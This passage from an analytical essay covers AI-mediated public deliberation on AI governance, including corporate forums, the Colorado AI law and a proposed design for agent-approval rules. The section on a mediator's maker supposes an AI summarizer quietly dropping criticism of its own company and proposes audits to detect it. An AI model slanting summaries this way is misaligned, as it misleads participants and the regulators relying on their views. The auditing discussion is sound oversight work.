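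This reply is right about variety as such. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) suggest a better standard in *Deliberative Distortions?*: whether people move closer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. By that standard, opinions can be too varied or not varied enough. Weighing the arguments should bring people together if they have heard only their own side, but it may spread them out if they had barely thought about the issue and mostly chose the middle of the scale. Social pressure, by contrast, tends to make people agree whatever the merits of the arguments.

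Organizers can't observe what people would think with unlimited information, but they can check whether the result depends on the mediator. If groups with human facilitators and groups with different AI systems all move towards a Saturday closure, the arguments for it are a plausible cause. If only the groups using one company's model do, that explanation fails, even if the closure sounds reasonable and the groups are satisfied. DeliberationBench runs a version of this test by comparing chatbots with human deliberation, and the chatbots matched the direction of opinion change reasonably well. Researchers have yet to run the same test on a mediator that writes for whole groups.

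## Using AI in public deliberation about AI governance

AI companies have begun to ask the public how AI should behave, often using software to run the discussion. When a model summarizes a debate about AI, the company that made it may gain or lose from the result, whereas it would have no stake in a debate about a market square.

### Early consultations

The best-known early case is Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it had 1,000 people draft an alternative, as Siu describes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). Participants voted on proposed principles in Polis and did not debate them with one another. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability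 rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues gave AI a larger role in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). They collected people's views in AI-run dialogues and used bridging to find points of consensus, which GPT-4 turned into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

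Meta's Community Forums are deliberative polls, so participants talk to each other. The 2023 forum on chatbots, which Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, plus a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes how participants considered 38 proposals in small groups on Stanford's automated platform. The proposals covered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human or remember past conversations.

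People who had never used a chatbot were more cautious than those who had, but the two groups' views generally moved closer together. Participants also came away with a better opinion of AI.

| Country | Thought AI has a positive impact | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
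| United States | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

A sceptic could fairly point out that a company with chatbots to promote held the event, and that more participants used chatbots and approved of AI afterwards. But these figures only compare participants before and after the event, and chatbot use may have been rising anyway. Participants evidently heard criticism too, since the share in Spain and the United States who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points.

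### Asking about AI agents

By 2025, companies were asking about AI agents, which can book travel or send money for their users. In November, 503 people in the United States and India took part in what Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab called the first Industry-Wide Forum. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as collaborators. The forum used the same platform as Meta's forum.

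Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to protect their privacy or get their approval before finalizing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing, and they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

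The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports that Meta and Stanford held a separate forum the same month on AI glasses and other wearable devices, with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. Among other things, participants considered who should decide where people may use AI glasses.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach more countries but involve less discussion. Participants answer questions online, add their own views and vote on other people's. The Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten of the more than a thousand participants in the sixth round preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. This agrees with the Industry-Wide Forum's findings, but the two results aren't fully independent, because the Project shared its findings with the forum's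 organizers.

In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about AI in democracy. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. Only 13.5% would use common ground identified by AI as the basis for new rules. The Collective Intelligence Project stresses that the poll is not representative. It recruited people through a website for paid research participants, and 67% of them were under 35.

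### A law that changed before it took effect

A deliberative poll in October 2025 dealt with the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which covered algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals on work, health care, housing, consumer rights and companies' legal duties. Control groups of 273 and 67 people did not deliberate.

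The Colorado sample was small for a poll about a Colorado law. With 52 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a comparison with the 67 controls has a margin of about 18. The poll could therefore detect only a very large difference between Coloradans who deliberated and those who didn't.

The law never took effect. Legislators had delayed it from February to June 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Under the new law, companies that use automated technology in important decisions about people must tell them. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for more information, correct inaccurate personal data and request a meaningful review by a human (summarized in Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*).

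As of late November, the new law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). When Polis signed it, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The details were also unsettled. The state published interim draft rules in October, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year to comply once the rules are final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

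It is hard to tell whether the deliberative poll influenced any of this. The new framework came from business, education and consumer-rights advocates whom Polis had brought together to end a two-year stalemate, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Vivek's summary, written for the legislature, mentions several task forces but not the poll. Legislators might have read the results without saying so, but participants would have had no way to find out whether the weekend had mattered.

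### When the mediator's maker has a stake

Suppose a participant says that a company's AI agent emptied her father's bank account and that the company blamed him for it. If an AI built by the same company writes the group's statement, it might turn this into "some participants raised concerns about errors". That sentence is true, but it leaves out that the company's agent made the error and that the company blamed her father.

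This wouldn't prove that the model was protecting its maker. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and omit uncommon views whatever the subject. For example, if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might put them in a general category called "community impact".

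Auditors could test whether a model favours its maker by giving it the same complaints twice, once about its maker and once about a rival, and counting how often its summaries include the criticism. If 80% of the summaries about the rival include it but only 50% of those about the maker do, the model is favouring its maker. If both rates are 50%, the model is summarizing poorly but not favouring its maker.

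The risk depends heavily on the AI's role. The Stanford platform mostly manages turns and displays arguments that people have already checked, so it has few chances to favour a company. GPT-4 had many more when it drafted policy clauses for Konya and colleagues. The experts and members of the public who revised its draft could correct a misleading clause, but they would have been less likely to notice a missing one. Private conversations with a chatbot also carry some risk, because Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots can shift people's views on how chatbots should behave.

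Using a rival's model would remove bias toward one company, but not toward interests that all AI companies share, which might include rules that let agents act with fewer interruptions. Weinberg recommends investing in open-source platforms under public control. Organizers who run an openly available model on their own computers also avoid the risk that a supplier will change the model during an event, which would give earlier and later groups different mediators.

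### Who chooses the questions?

Even a perfectly neutral mediator can't correct a slanted agenda. Meta lists the Industry-Wide Forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both questions presuppose that people will use agents, and neither covers who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. A forum's detailed proposals can go beyond its guiding questions, however.

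The organizers were open about the companies' commercial motives. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build trust with users. It is fine for companies to find out what their customers want, but someone who wants a convenient product as a customer can also want the law to restrict it as a citizen.

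In the sixth round of the Global Dialogues, nearly half of participants thought AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps, and most held the companies that build it primarily responsible for it. An AI company has less reason to commission a poll whose questions might produce those answers.

Briefings pose a similar problem. Few people can judge for themselves how often an AI agent makes mistakes, whereas in a debate about a road, most can judge whether the drive to hospital is long. The companies that make agents also hold much of the data. A briefing could be accurate and still slanted if it included how many seconds each approval takes but left out how much money approvals save.

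The Stanford lab's main safeguard is outside review. The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics at two Indian institutions checked the forum's briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions. This review should catch obvious promotion. But the Collective Intelligence Project also advised the forum and supplied it with survey findings, so it was not fully independent.

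Involving six companies instead of one is a weaker safeguard. One company can less easily steer the agenda towards its own product, but all six benefit if people come to accept AI agents. A consumer group with the power to add a question would do more to balance the agenda than a seventh company would.

### What happened to the results

After the Industry-Wide Forum, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the participants' perspectives "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Cohere already had those priorities, so her statement isn't evidence that the participants influenced anything. Meta's account of the forum describes the findings and recommends further consultation, but it doesn't name a product that changed as a result. Anthropic's new principle on disability is easier to trace to public input, but it was a single addition and the company decided what to adopt.

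In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% said a main reason they didn't have a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, argues that companies acting alone miss problems because of competition and internal blind spots. She also concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough", and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage deliberation.

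Making the results binding would be hard to justify, though. A few hundred unelected people would be making rules for everyone else, and Lafont's objection to deliberative polls would fully apply. A more modest requirement is that the decision-maker promise in advance to respond publicly to every recommendation and explain why it rejects any of them.

### A worked design: approval before high-stakes actions

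Colorado's new law offers people human review after an unfavourable decision about them, but it doesn't settle whether an AI agent should need its user's approval before it acts. A state regulator might have to decide whether to require approval before high-stakes actions, such as making a large payment or changing an order for medicine.

A yes-or-no vote would probably tell the regulator little, because most people in the Global Dialogues already favoured approval. It would be more useful to have participants rank four options:

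1. The agent must get approval before every high-stakes action.
2. It must get approval only if the action can't be undone or exceeds a limit the user has set.
3. It can act without approval, but the user can reverse the action within a day.
4. Companies may not offer agents for high-stakes actions at all.

These options make people consider the drawbacks of approval as well as its benefits. If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and a careful check takes a minute, the checks take half an hour. Many people would start tapping "approve" without reading, and the first option might then protect them less than the second. Someone who finds it difficult to use a screen might also prefer fewer requests.

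The regulator, not the companies, pays for the event. Companies can give evidence and correct factual errors in public, but an independent committee chooses the options. The committee includes an engineer who builds agents, a consumer advocate, a security researcher and someone who thinks the regulator should leave agents alone.

#### Who takes part

The event has 480 participants in 60 groups of eight. In Meta's 2023 forum, 9.4% of the people interviewed in the first survey took part. At that rate, the organizers would need to interview about 5,100 people to recruit 480. Another 480 people don't take part in the discussions. Half of them only answer the surveys, and half also read the briefing, which would help show how much the discussion adds.

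Using AI to facilitate a deliberation could distort the sample. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. On most subjects this would only reduce turnout, but in a debate about AI it would remove people from one side. The invitation should therefore promise a human facilitator to anyone who would otherwise refuse. The organizers put these people in extra groups, which they leave out of the comparison, and randomly assign everyone else to 30 groups with human facilitators or 30 with AI mediators.

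#### What people do and what AI does

The table shows who does what in the groups with AI mediators.

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write the briefing | Experts who disagree with one another | Companies control much of the evidence |
| Put it into plain language | AI, with both sides checking the result | Simplifying by hand is slow |
| Prepare each person | AI asks questions but doesn't suggest positions or wording | Reflective questioning improved discussions in one trial |
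| Manage speaking turns | Software | It costs less, and the Finnish trial found similar opinion changes |
| Raise missing arguments | AI, choosing from a list the committee has approved | An openly labelled bot broadened discussions |
| Deal with distress or disputes about the rules | A human on call | Someone must be able to overrule the software |
| Draft the group's statement | AI, with members editing each line | It takes seconds |
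| Write dissents | The dissenters | Models often miss unusual arguments |
| Choose an option | Participants, in a private vote | They are the ones the regulator is consulting |

Plain language matters in public deliberation. Sharoff reports that a European project assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that 92–96% of the sentences needed simplifying for readers such as migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. But a small change in wording could shift opinion, so experts on both sides have to approve the simplified text.

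AI personas should not replace human participants. In an experiment reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 368 personas worked in groups to draft rules for swarms of AI agents. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy in 90% of cases, and in another group's policy in 69%. This suggests that each group's policy reflected what its own personas wanted, but it doesn't show that real people would want the same rules. Some rules also appeared very often, which could reflect either shared concerns or the models' default answers. Organizers could use personas to rehearse the event and find confusing questions, then discard the personas' votes.

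#### The rules participants see

Every participant, in both kinds of group, gets the same short list:

- Before you disagree with someone, say what you think their point is and let them correct you.
- If someone asks for a reason, give one or say that you don't have one.
- Say whether you are describing something that has happened or something you expect to happen.
- Criticize any proposal or company as strongly as you like, but don't insult people in the group.
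- You don't have to agree, and nobody may ask you to reveal your vote.
- Every message from an AI carries a label. If you think it has misrepresented you, you can have a person check it.

The rules are specific because vague appeals for civility have not worked well. The fourth rule allows the woman whose father lost his savings to be angry with the company. Facilitators and software remind people of a rule when they break it, but only the human on call can remove someone.

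#### Recording dissent

Suppose 300 people choose the second option, 110 the first, 45 the third and 25 the fourth. The final report lists all four numbers next to the recommendation. It doesn't describe the result as "broad support for user control", even though supporters of the first three options might all accept that phrase.

Any 24 participants, or 5% of the total, can publish a joint dissent of up to two pages in the main report. The 25 people who want to ban these agents would just qualify. Anyone else can add 200 words in an appendix. AI can help dissenters with spelling or translation if they ask, but they approve the final wording. The regulator must answer both the recommendation and the joint dissents.

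#### What to measure

Before and after the event, participants privately rank the options and rate about 30 considerations. One consideration might be "Most people will approve requests without reading them." Researchers use these answers to calculate each group's Deliberative Reason Index.

Participants also predict how someone with a different first choice rated five of the considerations, which tests their understanding. Another survey a year later would show whether any improvement lasted.

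Researchers should also check whether groups moved towards the initial views of the people who used AI most, since those people may sound like experts without knowing more about the risks.

#### What to audit

Before the event, independent auditors run the name-swapping test and insert rare concerns into large sets of comments, using the same model and instructions that the organizers plan to use. Weinberg proposes that organizers use an AI tool only if it preserves dissenting and uncommon contributions about as often as human summarizers do. The auditors publish the instructions and test results, and the organizers don't change the model until the event is over.

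During the event, each participant can see which sentences of the group's statement draw on their comments, and flag any that misrepresent what they said. Afterwards, the auditors compare the groups with AI mediators to those with human facilitators. If the AI-mediated groups moved much further towards the third option, for example, the regulator should find out why before relying on their votes.

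With 30 groups of each kind, comparing how much results vary between groups would probably detect a mediator that pulled every group about 40% of the way to a common point, but could easily miss a weaker pull. The regulator could reduce that risk by pooling audits from several events that used the same model and instructions.

The regulator commits in advance to publishing its reply within 90 days. For each recommendation and joint dissent, it says what it will do, by when, and which evidence persuaded it. If it chooses the third option after most participants chose the second, it has to explain what information it had that they lacked.
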